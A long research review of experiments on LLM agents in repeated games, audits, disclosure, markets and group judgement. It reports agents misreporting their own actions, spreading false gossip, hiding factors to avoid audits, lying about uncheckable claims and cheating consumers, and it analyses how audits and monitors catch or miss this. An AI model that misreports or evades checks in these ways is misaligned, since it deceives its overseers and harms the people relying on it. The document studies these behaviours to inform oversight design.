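A sender may never meet the same receiver again but still meet others who have heard about it. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a donation game, in which the donor can give up *c* so that the recipient gains a larger amount *b*. Agents alternate between the two roles and never meet the same partner twice, so recipients can't repay a donor directly. In the version with gossip, the recipient publishes a comment on the donor in one of five tones.

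Suppose donors help only agents that have always helped others. A donor then gives up *c* now to gain *b* in the next round, so helping is worthwhile if the discount factor is at least *c*/*b*, or 0.2 when *b* is 5 and *c* is 1. If agents can make only threats they would carry out, never helping is the only equilibrium when there is no gossip or when everyone knows which round is the last. Even with gossip and no known end, never helping remains an equilibrium, so cooperation isn't guaranteed in theory.

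The table shows how often donors helped when the agents were told that the game had no end and the discount factor was 0.99. The researchers use the label "reasoning" for models that tend to work through a problem before answering.

| Model | Type | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o Mini | Chat | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 8% | 60% |
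| Llama 4 Maverick | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | Reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | Reasoning | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | Reasoning | 0% | 69% |

Gossip increased cooperation in every model, though by very different amounts. Each condition had only five runs, and the results for Gemini, Qwen and Kimi varied a lot between runs.

The reasoning models followed the theory more closely. They mostly refused to help when the game had a known end, even with gossip, and helped more as the discount factor rose. Some chat models kept helping in games with a known end, where the equilibrium is to stop helping. That makes them more pleasant partners in this game, but their cooperation is little evidence of whether the incentives are working.

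Judging from the reported scores, each agent made only four decisions as a donor in these games, so the endless future and the discount factor existed only in the instructions. The experiment shows that models can reason correctly about a future described to them, but it does not show whether a deployed agent would give the same weight to a future that nobody mentions.

The instructions also told agents to maximize their own long-term payoff. Adding an explanation of the game's equilibria helped some weaker models but wasn't the main reason for the cooperation. The agents still had to work out whom to help and what to publish.

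Gossip is itself a report, but a recipient in the donation game gains nothing directly by lying about a donor, because the two never meet again. In a market, though, an agent could benefit from slandering a competitor. Zhu and colleagues tested a version of this threat by adding two agents that never helped, praised each other and falsely criticized everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the two colluders because the ordinary agents compared the gossip with their own experience.

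In another variation, donors reported on their own behaviour and could lie about it. Strong reasoning models remained cooperative and honest, which is possible in theory when future help is valuable enough. Weaker models sometimes refused to help but claimed to have helped, which reduced their long-term payoffs.

Cooperation fell sharply when agents could gossip only by publishing a 1 or a 0 with no agreed meaning. Even with an agreed meaning, several models cooperated less than they did with full comments. In the theoretical model, a simple signal is enough for cooperation because everyone already knows what it means and how to respond.

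### Whether messages make behaviour steadier

Messages can also change how predictable an agent is, whether or not it keeps its word. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small open-weight models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt, Snowdrift or Harmony, where cooperating is always the better choice. Half the pairs exchanged one-sentence messages before each choice. The prompts included the payoffs and history, but not a suggested strategy or the length of the game.

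Agents switched actions between consecutive rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. With messages, agents became significantly steadier in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and story, and less steady in five. All five involved stories about social or team situations.

Much of this improvement came from agents no longer alternating between cooperation and defection. Without messages, 91.5% of Qwen 2.5 agents switched every round, even in Harmony, usually in step with their partners, so that both cooperated and then both defected. Granite 3.3 behaved similarly. With messages, switching fell by 83 percentage points for Qwen and 74 for Granite, but only 15 for Gemma 2 and 8 for Falcon 3. Larger models may not alternate this way, in which case they would have less to gain from messages.

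To separate the effect of a message's content from the effect of its presence, the researchers replayed earlier decisions with different text in the prompt. The table shows by how many percentage points each kind of text lowered the expected switching rate, compared with no message. A negative number means more switching.

| Text in the prompt | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
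| The partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Unrelated text | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Unrelated text presented as the partner's message | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

Message content mattered most for Qwen, whose behaviour was steadied 21 points more by its partner's real message than by unrelated text in the same format. For Falcon, unrelated text steadied behaviour as much as a real message did. For Gemma and Granite, the latest real message had almost no steadying effect. Granite's large improvement in actual play must therefore have come mostly from something else, such as earlier messages or the history of play they produced. The replays also used histories from games with messages, where agents had already settled down, so there was less switching left to remove.

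Messages increased cooperation and reduced switching. The increase in cooperation contradicts the prediction for a single Prisoner's Dilemma, in which defecting is better whatever the partner promises. In a repeated game with no known end, cooperation can be an equilibrium with these payoffs if the discount factor is at least 0.5. But messages reduced switching less in the stag hunt (39 points) than in the Prisoner's Dilemma (46), although theory suggests they should help most in the stag hunt, where the players mainly need to coordinate.

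A partner's last action also changed the effect of its message. In a further test, Lorè and colleagues gave agents either a standard message about mutual benefit or a selfish one. Compared with the standard message, the selfish one raised Gemma's expected switching by 12 points when the partner had just cooperated and lowered it by 24 points when the partner had just defected. Gemma therefore switched less when the partner's message matched the partner's last action, as one would expect if it judged messages against past behaviour. The researchers didn't measure whether the agents' own messages matched what they went on to do.

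## Experiments with audits and evidence requirements

In the repeated games, agents could announce anything without being fined or asked for proof. Other experiments add fines or requirements for proof and measure whether agents' reports improve.

### Audited claims in a trading game

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, had one copy of GPT-4.1 act as a trader and another as a risk manager who approves or rejects the trader's proposals. Only the trader knows whether a trade is meant to reduce risk or to speculate, and how close it comes to the firm's limits. With each proposal, the trader can send a short explanation and four claims in a fixed format. The claims state the trade's intent, whether its risk is within the limit, whether its exposure to price changes is within bounds, and how confident the trader is. The manager audits each proposal with probability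 *q* and checks *B* of the four claims in an audit.

As in the inspection game, the trader gains *V* if a false report succeeds and loses *L* if an audit exposes it. The model also counts the effort of writing reasons. Let *d* be the chance of detection, *e*<sub>h</sub> the effort of writing an honest explanation and *e*<sub>f</sub> the effort of writing a false one. Honesty then pays at least as well as misreporting when

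*d*(*V* + *L*) ≥ *V* + *e*<sub>h</sub> − *e*<sub>f</sub>.

A false explanation is easier to deter when it takes more effort. (The published inequality swaps the two effort terms by mistake, but this version follows from the payoffs given with it.) If both explanations take the same effort, the condition becomes the deterrence threshold of the inspection game, *V*/(*V* + *L*).

About half the episodes involved a borderline trade, which reduced risk and obeyed the limits but came within 8% of them. With the four claims, the manager approved more than 96% of these trades at every audit rate. Without claims, it approved about 9% when it never audited and none when it always audited. The table shows the two agents' combined payoff per borderline trade.

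| Audit rate | With claims | Without claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.64 | 0.24 |
| 30% | 1.61 | 0.13 |
| 100% | 1.54 | −0.07 |

Most of this gap arises because the protocol instructs the manager to reject any proposal without claims unless the trade is comfortably within the limits. Every borderline trade was safe, so each of those rejections was a mistake. The experiment shows that claims get proposals past a rule that requires them, but not how much they would help a manager free to judge for itself. It also doesn't show whether ordinary prose would have worked as well, since no condition allowed prose alone.

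### Whether the audits kept the trader honest

Bańka and Chudziak also varied the trader's incentives at an audit rate of 30%. The third column below gives the audit rate that the deterrence condition requires if every audit exposes every false report and writing effort is equal. "Bad approvals" is the share of approved trades that broke the limits.

| Setting | *V* and *L* | Audit rate required | Bad approvals |
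|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 and 2 | 33% | 0.2% |
| High temptation | 2 and 1 | 67% | 0.4% |
| Heavy penalty | 1 and 4 | 20% | 0.0% |

With a 30% audit rate, honesty maximizes a trader's payoff only under the heavy penalty. In the other two settings, a trader that maximized its payoff would misreport whenever it had a bad trade to sell, yet bad approvals stayed below 0.5%. Bańka and Chudziak conclude that the audits restrain deception even when the incentives favour it. But with the baseline payoffs, bad approvals were also below 1% when the manager never audited.

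The rule against unsupported proposals can't fully explain this either, because it stops a trader that sends no claims but not one that fills in all four fields falsely. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4.1 rarely made the false claims it needed to get a bad trade approved. The paper mentions more deception when temptation was high and there were no audits, but it gives no figures for that case, which would be the best test of whether the audits mattered.

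The results for smaller audits support the same conclusion. Of the audits that checked all four claims, 26% found a problem. If each of those cases contained at least one false claim, checking one claim at random should have found a problem in at least 6% of audits. It found none, perhaps because the problems were contradictions between claims, which can't be detected by checking only one. The rate of bad approvals was still only 0.6%. Bańka and Chudziak interpret this as deterrence by spot checks, but these audits imposed no penalties because they never found a problem.

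### Audits that depend on what the sender reports

There is better evidence that audits change what models report, though the change is not always an improvement. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studies reports in which a model states how much various factors influenced an answer. If auditors concentrate on the factors a model reports as important, the model can avoid an audit of a factor by reporting its influence as zero.

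A programmed agent that maximized its score did this, but it became truthful again when every factor had a minimum chance of being audited, regardless of what the agent had reported. Five language models responded strongly when the researchers spelled out the incentives. They shifted in the same direction over several rounds of feedback, but less.

An operator that audits only what agents mention will encourage them to mention less. A coding agent that reports three risky changes and gets three audits has a reason to report only two next time. In Das and colleagues' model, the audit rate also depends on the claim, but a sender can avoid an audit only by claiming a smaller payment.

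### Claims that are only partly checkable

Real reports often mix facts that a receiver can check with judgments that it can't. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) models such reports in a game called MixTalk. The sender knows 12 or 24 attributes of a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and the receiver has to estimate them all. Half the attributes are checkable. Each attribute the sender describes slightly reduces its payoff, and it receives a large penalty if a check contradicts its description. Each check reduces the receiver's payoff, and the receiver can make only a few.

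Five models played both roles against one another. The receiver's payoff is, to within rounding, its accuracy minus what it spends on checks.

| Receiver | Accuracy, 12 attributes | Spent on checks | Payoff | Accuracy, 24 attributes | Spent on checks | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
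| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.02 |

The models were almost equally accurate, so nearly all the difference in payoffs came from how much they spent on checks. GPT-4.1-mini spent over three times as much as GPT-5-mini but got no more information from them. Chu and Huang found the same fault in models that bought useless tests.

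The researchers reduced this waste by telling Grok how often the best receivers in the tournament had checked each kind of claim and giving it a budget slightly above theirs. In the game with 24 attributes, Grok's spending on checks fell by about 19% and its payoff rose by 6.5%. With 12 attributes, its payoff rose by less than 1%.

Mahmud and colleagues also measured how far each receiver's payoff fell short of the best that any of the five models had achieved in reply to the same message. On a payoff scale from −1 to 1, the average shortfall was 0.19 for GPT-5-mini and 0.86 for GPT-4.1-mini, each with the sender it handled worst. The best possible payoff is unknown and could be higher than any model achieved, so these figures probably understate how much the models could improve.

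As senders, most models lied more about attributes the receiver couldn't check. With 24 attributes, Kimi's score for false claims was 0.20 on checkable attributes and 0.40 on uncheckable ones. GPT-4.1-mini made no false claims about either kind. Its average payoff as a sender was 0.46, and the highest was 0.52, so lying may not have helped the other models much.

The researchers replayed the game between Grok as sender and GPT-5-mini as receiver under two other rules to isolate the effect of checks. With no checks and no charge for claims, Grok made far more false claims. When the receiver automatically saw the true value of every attribute Grok described, false claims nearly disappeared, but Grok left out more of the unfavourable attributes. GPT-5-mini was most accurate under automatic disclosure and least accurate without checks.

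Disclosure theory predicts that a sceptical receiver can overcome such omissions by assuming the worst about whatever the sender leaves out. The models didn't do this consistently. In the ordinary game with 24 attributes, senders left out attributes that made up at least half of what mattered to their payoff. As receivers, Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini assumed that the missing attributes were about average. Some omissions are innocent, because senders incur a penalty for every claim, but a receiver that assumes missing attributes are average gives senders little reason to disclose below-average ones.

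### Verifiability and reputation in a market for experts

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, compared a rule about evidence with a rule about track records. Four experts sold repairs to four consumers, all copies of GPT-5.1. Each consumer had an equal chance of a small or a big problem, and only the experts could tell which. A cheap repair cost the expert 2 and fixed only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and fixed both kinds. A consumer whose problem was solved earned 10 minus the price, and one who stayed out of the market earned 1.6.

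With no rule, an expert can use the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Under *verifiability*, consumers see which treatment they got, so the expert can't charge for a different one, but it can still use the wrong treatment. In theory, competition should lead experts to set prices of 3 and 7, which earn them a profit of 1 on either treatment. They then have no reason to choose the wrong one, and the market's total income doubles from 12 to 24 per round.

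In markets that lasted one round, GPT-5.1's consumers didn't follow this logic. Under verifiability, experts told to maximize their own payoff charged 5 and 9 on average, which gave them a profit of 3 on either treatment, and no consumer bought from them. Experts with no stated objective charged 4 and 7, so the cheap treatment was more profitable. A consumer who expected to receive only that treatment would gain 1 on average by buying, less than by staying out, but every consumer bought. Erlei and Meub conclude that consumers looked at price levels and ignored the incentives those prices gave the expert. The consumers who stayed out still avoided a loss, because the self-interested experts planned to cheat even though both treatments were equally profitable.

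A *liability* rule, which required experts to solve the consumer's problem, brought every consumer into the market. Experts still overcharged, but this only moved money from consumers to experts.

Erlei and Meub then ran markets of 16 rounds, in some of which consumers could recognize the experts they had used before. In theory, this kind of reputation won't help, because everyone knows when the game ends. The table shows total income over the 16 rounds, out of a possible 384.

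| Experts | Neither rule | Reputation | Verifiability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stated objective, as reported | 234 | 322 | 129 | 242 |
| No stated objective, adjusted | 172 | 203 | 191 | 193 |
| Self-interested, as reported | 244 | 156 | 158 | 201 |
| Self-interested, adjusted | 162 | 172 | 187 | 192 |

Reported income is lower with verifiability in three of four comparisons and higher with reputation in three of four. But these figures are hard to reconcile with the experts' behaviour. Total income depends on how many consumers buy and how many problems get solved, not on prices. In the market with reputation and no stated objective, experts gave the cheap treatment for 87% of big problems. If half of all problems were big, the average income per sale should have been about 3.4. The reported income implies about 5.5 per sale, which fits only if about 27% of the problems were big.

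By the same calculation, the share of big problems ranged from 27% to 60% across the eight markets, so the reported incomes probably reflect luck in the mix of problems as well as the rules. The adjusted rows keep the published rates of trade and cheating but assume that half the problems were big. With this adjustment, verifiability raises income in three of the four comparisons, by 19 to 25, mostly because more consumers buy. Reputation raises it in all four, by 2 to 31. The gains are modest, and every market still reaches only about half of the possible income.

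Income stayed low because the experts kept cheating. They under-treated at least 97% of big problems in all of these markets except the one with reputation, no verifiability and no stated objective. Consumers kept buying from experts who had cheated them, as long as prices were low. In Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter's earlier experiment with people, verifiability cut under-treatment from 73% to 53%, and adding reputation cut it to 36%.

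Instructions had a much larger effect. When the researchers told experts to care only about fairness or only about the total payoff, under-treatment fell to between 0 and 13%, and total income was close to the maximum in most conditions. The experts earned less as a result, and some sold at a loss. A company can give such instructions to its own agents but not to a supplier's agents, for which a rule would be most useful.

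### Contracts that require evidence for a change of view

The remaining experiments test rules for groups of agents that judge a shared question. Alqithami (2026), in *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts*, proposes that agents agree before a discussion on what evidence will permit a change of view. Software outside the agents, called a router, keeps the official record of each agent's beliefs. When messages arrive, the router follows these steps:

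1. It discards any attached evidence that fails a validity check, for example because it is out of date or belongs to another task.
2. It looks for the highest-priority condition in the contract that the remaining evidence meets, such as "a valid source contradicts the current answer".
3. If it finds one, it makes the agreed change and records the evidence that permitted it.
4. If not, it applies a fallback, which keeps the agent's leading answer and may lower its confidence.

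Alqithami proves that, with a suitable fallback, messages without valid evidence cannot change an agent's leading answer or raise its confidence, however many agents repeat them. The proof covers only the official record, so a model may still be persuaded in its own reasoning. Valid evidence may also be wrong.

One test used 3,000 questions that GPT-4o had answered alone and again after seeing other agents' answers. GPT-4o got 72.4% right alone and 69.8% after discussion and reflection. None of the messages contained valid evidence, so the contract restored the original answers. This blocked 327 harmful changes, but also 249 beneficial ones.

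In a second test, which allowed evidence, the small model Qwen2.5-7B judged whether scientific research supported each of 200 claims. Another model, the validator, decided whether retrieved passages supported or contradicted each claim. Some conditions added messages from a supposed majority that argued against Qwen's first answer.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 49.0% |
| With retrieved passages | 61.5% |
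| With passages and majority pressure | 33.5% |
| Same, but a new answer must cite a retrieved document | 33.5% |
| Same, under the contract | 53.0% |
| Same contract, but the fallback is the answer given under pressure | 29.5% |

In this experiment, requiring a citation made no difference unless something also checked that the cited evidence supported the answer. Under pressure, the model cited a retrieved document in 196 of its 200 answers, and 132 of those answers were wrong.

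The contract recovered much of the accuracy lost to pressure, mainly by keeping the original answer, which it did for 149 claims. Without that fallback, its advantage disappeared. It accepted 51 answers on evidence, of which 31 were correct. Compared with the model alone, it made 20 beneficial changes and 12 harmful ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Where there is no pressure, the contract could well lower accuracy, since the model scored 61.5% when it used the passages freely.

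In a simulation by Alqithami, an overly strict contract lowered accuracy, and stricter contracts didn't help when the pieces of evidence shared the same errors. The 25 programmed agents were given five pieces of evidence, each with a 20% chance of being mislabelled. When the contract required one or three pieces in favour of an answer, final accuracy was 91.5%, the same as for agents that used the evidence without a contract. When it required all five, accuracy fell to 51.1%, because all five labels agree only about a third of the time. When the errors were perfectly correlated, accuracy was 84.0% at every threshold, because the labels were either all right or all wrong and requiring more agreement couldn't reveal an error.

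### Credibility scores that shift influence

A contract applies the same evidence requirements to every agent, whatever its record. In He, Feng and colleagues' *Credibility Governance* (2026), agents instead gain or lose influence according to their record. They vote on which of two research topics deserves resources. Each vote's weight is proportional to the agent's confidence and grows exponentially with its credibility score.

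After each round, an agent's credibility changes by

0.1 × Δ*S* × *e*<sup>−0.5*r*</sup>,

where *r* is the share of resources going to the topic it backed and Δ*S* is the change in that topic's public signal. The signal rises when support for a topic grows, especially among credible agents, and a penalty reduces it when support surges among agents with low credibility. The last factor rewards backing a topic early. For the same Δ*S*, an agent gains about 35% more credit if the topic has 20% of the resources than if it has 80%.

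The score never uses the outcome, so an agent earns credit when support for its topic is growing faster, even if the topic is bad. Ev-Trust's ratings also leave out whether a reply was true. The designers chose this because results in their setting arrive late and with errors, and because rewarding agents for measured progress worked much worse in their tests.

The simulation had 100 language-model agents, 70 of which began by backing the inferior topic. With credibility scores, the group moved to the better topic over 30 rounds. With equal votes or votes weighted by wealth, it drifted further from the better topic. Agents that saw only the topics' progress improved slowly. Removing the credibility updates, the penalty on surges or the reward for early backing made the results worse. With credibility scores, the group also recovered faster after a burst of misinformation and tolerated more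 attackers than with votes weighted by wealth.

The set-up helped, because the main simulation made only ten agents very hard to persuade, and all ten began on the right side. The published formulas also seem too weak to produce the reported shift in influence. If a topic's share jumps from 30% to 60% in one round, its supporters gain only about 2% more influence, and they lose most of that when growth stops. Either the program scales the scores differently, or much of the improvement has another source, such as agents' reactions to the public signal.

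A drawback of the rule is that an agent can lose influence for being right while support for its view is falling. He and his colleagues also identify conditions in which the rule fails. It does no better than chance when observations are extremely noisy, and it can give influence to the wrong agents when the public signal is consistently biased. Strong early coordination can also distort it. They haven't tested the rule against groups that secretly pay for support, or against attackers that build up credibility before exploiting it, as the opportunist in Sobel's model does.

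### Rewards for truthful reports when nobody knows the answer

Audits and contracts require some way to establish the truth. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a reward calculated only from the reports themselves. Several models judge whether each answer in a batch is right or wrong, and each model's reward depends on how its verdicts relate to those of the others.

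Rewarding simple agreement would fail, because all the judges could say "right" every time. The method instead splits the batch into two halves and, for each pair of judges, makes a two-by-two table of their verdicts on each half. It then multiplies the tables' determinants. (A table's determinant is the product of the two counts of agreement minus the product of the two counts of disagreement.)

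Suppose each half has four answers, two right and two wrong, and both judges are always correct. Each table then counts two answers that both judges mark "right", two that both mark "wrong", and no disagreements. Its determinant is 2 × 2 − 0 × 0 = 4, and the reward is 4 × 4 = 16. If one judge instead marks every answer "right", each determinant is 2 × 0 − 2 × 0 = 0, so the reward is also zero.

A judge that reverses every verdict gets −4 in each half, so the product is again 16. Perfect honesty and perfect inversion therefore earn the same reward. To deal with this, the method starts from models that are already roughly truthful and allows only small changes.

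Chen and colleagues prove that a judge maximizes its expected reward by reporting truthfully, whatever the other judges do, if three conditions hold. A batch must have at least four similar tasks, each judge must use the same strategy throughout, and the judges' errors must be independent given the true answer. They tested the method with three judges of about seven billion parameters each. The table compares the judges' majority vote after ten rounds of updates with the most accurate single judge before the updates and with the best alternative method.

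| Questions | Best single judge before | Best alternative | Peer rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 90.4% | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 82.9% | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| MMLU (many academic subjects) | 62.7% | 60.0% | 70.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 17.4% | 18.1% | 22.5% |

The gains on ARC-Challenge and MMLU are substantial, but on GPQA even the improved score is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The judges also had no reason to lie. The reward entered a formula that adjusted the probabilities of their verdicts, so the experiment shows a better way to combine honest but unreliable judgments, but doesn't show that the reward would make a dishonest agent truthful.

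The method requires several judges and repeated rounds on a batch of similar questions, so it is of little use for a single urgent report. It is also vulnerable to errors that judges share. Suppose half of all answers are right, and two judges that assess them honestly are each correct 90% of the time. If half the answers are long, and length is unrelated to correctness, the judges would earn about 2.4 times as much if both called every long answer right and every short one wrong. Chen and colleagues rule this out by assuming independent errors, which they justify by running the judges separately. But separate models often learn from similar data, and copies of one model are likely to make many of the same mistakes.

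## Studies of groups in which reports rest on other reports

Agreement is weak evidence when agents share errors or have read one another's reports before making their own. Suppose ten agents tell a coordinator that a bug fix works. Each is right 70% of the time when it judges alone, and half of all fixes work. If all ten judged alone, their unanimous verdict would be wrong about once in 4,800 cases. If the last eight repeated the first two, it would be wrong in 15.5% of cases, the same as for two independent agents that agree. With the payoffs used earlier (*b* = 10, *l* = 30, *k* = 2), the coordinator should rely on the independent verdict but check the copied one.

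Shared errors reduce the value of agreement in a similar way, even if no agent copies another. If any two agents' errors have correlation *r*, the average of *n* equally accurate estimates is only as precise as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. At *r* = 0.44, the average of ten estimates is about as precise as that of two independent ones, and even a thousand estimates are equivalent to fewer than 2.3.

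### How a cascade starts

A *cascade* is a run of agents that copy earlier judgements and disregard their own information. *How fragile are information cascades?* (Peres, Rácz and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with students who each draw a ball from an urn in secret and then announce which colour they think is in the majority. Agents are in the same position if each privately runs a test that is right, say, 70% of the time, and they then announce in turn whether a fix works.

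1. The first agent announces its test result.
2. The second agent infers that result from the announcement. If its own test agrees, it announces the same verdict. If not, the evidence is balanced, and we assume that it follows its own test.
3. If the first two announcements match, the third agent copies them whatever its own test shows, because one contrary result can't outweigh two.
4. The fourth agent knows that the third would have copied in any case. It has learned nothing new, so it copies too, and so does everyone after it.

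The first two tests are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. In the other 42% of cases they cancel out, and the next two agents start the process again. The copied choice is therefore wrong about 15.5% of the time, or 9/(49 + 9).

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of the cascade model in which an agent with balanced evidence tosses a coin to choose. A second matching announcement is then weaker evidence, because it may reflect only the coin toss. The copied choice is wrong in about 24.7% of cases.

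Every agent in these models reasons correctly. An agent whose test contradicts two earlier announcements will be right 70% of the time if it copies them and 30% of the time if it follows its own test. But copying them hides its test result from the others, so the group stops learning. As Bikhchandani and colleagues explain, this problem disappears if agents can see one another's private information as well as their choices. A hundred agents that published their test results would choose wrongly less than once in 10,000 cases. Reports that include their evidence are therefore useful even among agents that never lie, because a receiver can see how many separate tests ten agreeing reports are based on.

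A cascade is easy to break because it rests on little evidence. An agent whose own test is right 90% of the time should trust that test even if it contradicts any number of copied announcements. Peres and colleagues study another remedy, in which some agents act only on their own information. The others know how common these independent agents are but can't identify them. If the cascade is wrong, 70% of the independent agents will contradict it, compared with 30% if it is right, so the others can eventually tell whether it is right.

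Independent agents also make more mistakes, so the best share of them shrinks as the line grows. For tests that are right 70% of the time, the formula gives a share of about 24/*t* at position *t*. The first two dozen agents should all ignore one another, but only about one in forty should around the thousandth position. With these shares, the error rate falls as roughly 7/*t* in the long run.

### Errors passed down a chain

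In a pipeline, each agent builds on the previous one's output. One might write a specification, for instance, and the next might write code from it. Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, model how errors accumulate in such a chain. Each agent makes a new error with probability *g*. If its input is already wrong, it catches the error with probability ρ. When a share *m* of inputs is wrong, the share of wrong outputs is

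*g* + (1 − *g*)(1 − ρ)*m*.

The first term counts new errors, and the second counts inherited errors that the agent misses. In a long chain, the share settles where the output equals the input, which gives

*m* = *g*/(*g* + ρ − *g*ρ).

The table shows the results when *g* = 0.05 and the first input is correct.

| Catch rate, ρ | Wrong after ten agents | Wrong in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.1% | 100% |
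| 0.2 | 19.5% | 20.8% |
| 0.5 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.9 | 5.5% | 5.5% |

Without checks, every long chain eventually goes wrong. If agents catch half of the errors they inherit (ρ = 0.5), the error rate stays below 10% however long the chain is. Raising ρ to 0.9 lowers the rate by only another four percentage points. Even perfect checks would leave 5% of outputs wrong, because each agent checks only its input and can still make a new error.

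In the inspection game, auditing 21% of reports was enough to prevent fabrication, but penalties don't deter honest mistakes. If agents check a fifth of their inputs, they catch at most a fifth of the errors they inherit, and about 21% of outputs are still wrong in the long run.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which fails if the tool that caused an error also runs the test for it. Anand and Singh therefore consider a test that uses few resources but catches fewer errors when a shared tool degrades, and checks that use more resources but don't depend on the tool. In a restricted version of the model, an agent should use the first test, if at all, only while it thinks the tool is probably working properly. Once its doubt passes some level, it should switch to one fixed alternative, which can be no check at all if the independent checks use too many resources. The evidence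 comes almost entirely from simulations of the same model, which can confirm the algebra but not the error rates of real pipelines.

### Narrow attention

An agent in a large group may see many reports but use only a few. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, model agents that start with independent estimates and repeatedly adjust them towards those of their peers. Each peer has a score that combines how much an agent sees of it with how central it is in the network. The agent weights each peer in proportion to its score raised to the power 1/β, where β is the width of the agent's attention. If one peer scores twice as high as another, it gets 67% of their combined weight at β = 1, 91% at β = 0.3 and 56% at β = 3.

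The researchers measure the result by *effective sample size*, the number of independent estimates whose simple average would be as precise as the group's final estimate. If the final estimate is the average of two agents' initial estimates, the effective sample size is two, even if the group has a thousand members.

When attention is narrow enough and nearly everyone's highest-scoring source is the same agent, the effective sample size provably can't exceed eight, however large the group. As attention narrows further, that ceiling falls to two. Wide attention raises the effective sample size to the full size of the group only if links run in both directions and every agent has the same number of them. For 99 agents that each exchange messages only with one coordinator, the formula gives an effective sample size of about four even at the widest attention, because half the weight falls on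 the coordinator's initial estimate. These results describe groups that keep revising for a long time and hold only loosely to their initial estimates.

In experiments with language models, narrow attention again produced herding and wide attention improved accuracy. However, software used the formula to decide which peers each agent could read. The experiments therefore show the effects of restricting what agents see, but not how narrowly a model attends to the messages it receives.

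Liu and colleagues also propose reducing herding by lowering the weight of any source that receives more than its share of attention. At the limit of this adjustment, every agent has the same total influence, and herding disappears from the model. Equal influence is ideal if all agents start with equally accurate estimates, but if some agents are known to be more accurate, it wastes information that a good reputation system would use.

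### Herding among language models

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Music Lab experiment. In 2006, Salganik, Dodds and Watts let people choose among 48 unfamiliar songs and showed some of them how often others had downloaded each one.

In the new version, agents took turns to pick four of 48 song titles, read those songs' lyrics and decide which to recommend. The researchers ran the experiment separately with each of 13 models. For each model, one group of 1,440 agents did not see other agents' choices. Eight groups of 720 saw running counts of recommendations, and another eight also saw the titles ranked by those counts. With eight parallel groups, the researchers could see whether the same songs became popular each time.

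Every model's recommendations changed when agents saw counts. Hashemi and colleagues measured how far each group's recommendations differed from those of agents that chose alone. On average, the difference was about nine times as large as in Music Lab when agents saw only counts, and four times as large when they also saw rankings. Early choices made by chance had lasting effects. For all 13 models, when agents also saw rankings, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents that chose alone did.

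The human groups partly corrected themselves. In 15 of 16 groups, later downloads matched people's independent preferences better than earlier ones. Among the language models, the match sometimes improved and sometimes worsened, and with rankings the average change was close to zero.

Models designed to reason before answering herded less. The other models departed from their independent choices 2.4 times as far as the reasoning models did with counts, and 3.2 times as far with rankings. With rankings, GPT-5 departed about as far as people had. Models with higher scores on a general index of ability also tended to herd less, so the strongest current models, which the researchers didn't test, may herd less too.

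The comparison with people is rough. People listened to the songs and chose how many to try, while the agents read lyrics and had to pick exactly four. The agents also chose from titles alone, so they had little information of their own and it was fairly reasonable to follow the counts. Herding weakened but didn't disappear when the agents could pick 12 songs.

The counts also depended on how many readers each song had, not only on how much they liked it. A song with fifty recommendations might have had sixty readers, and one with no recommendations might have had no readers. Similarly, a coordinator that sees ten endorsements of a bug fix can't tell what share of reviewers endorsed it unless it also knows how many agents examined the fix.

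### Whether models are easier to mislead than to correct

There is no right answer when choosing between songs, so following others' choices isn't necessarily a mistake. Other researchers let a model answer a factual or reasoning question alone, then show it what its peers supposedly answered and ask again.

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested how four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters changed their answers in response to six simulated peers. In a mixed group, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. The share of right answers that models abandoned rose from 15.6% with the mixed group to 62.9% when all six peers were wrong. The share of wrong answers that they corrected rose less, from 32.7% with the mixed group to 51.5% when all six were right.

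In the mixed group, though, the right answer had the most votes, which would help models keep right answers and correct wrong ones. Using this group as the baseline therefore makes wrong peers look more influential than right ones. Qu and colleagues also point out that the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, which limits how much its peers can help.

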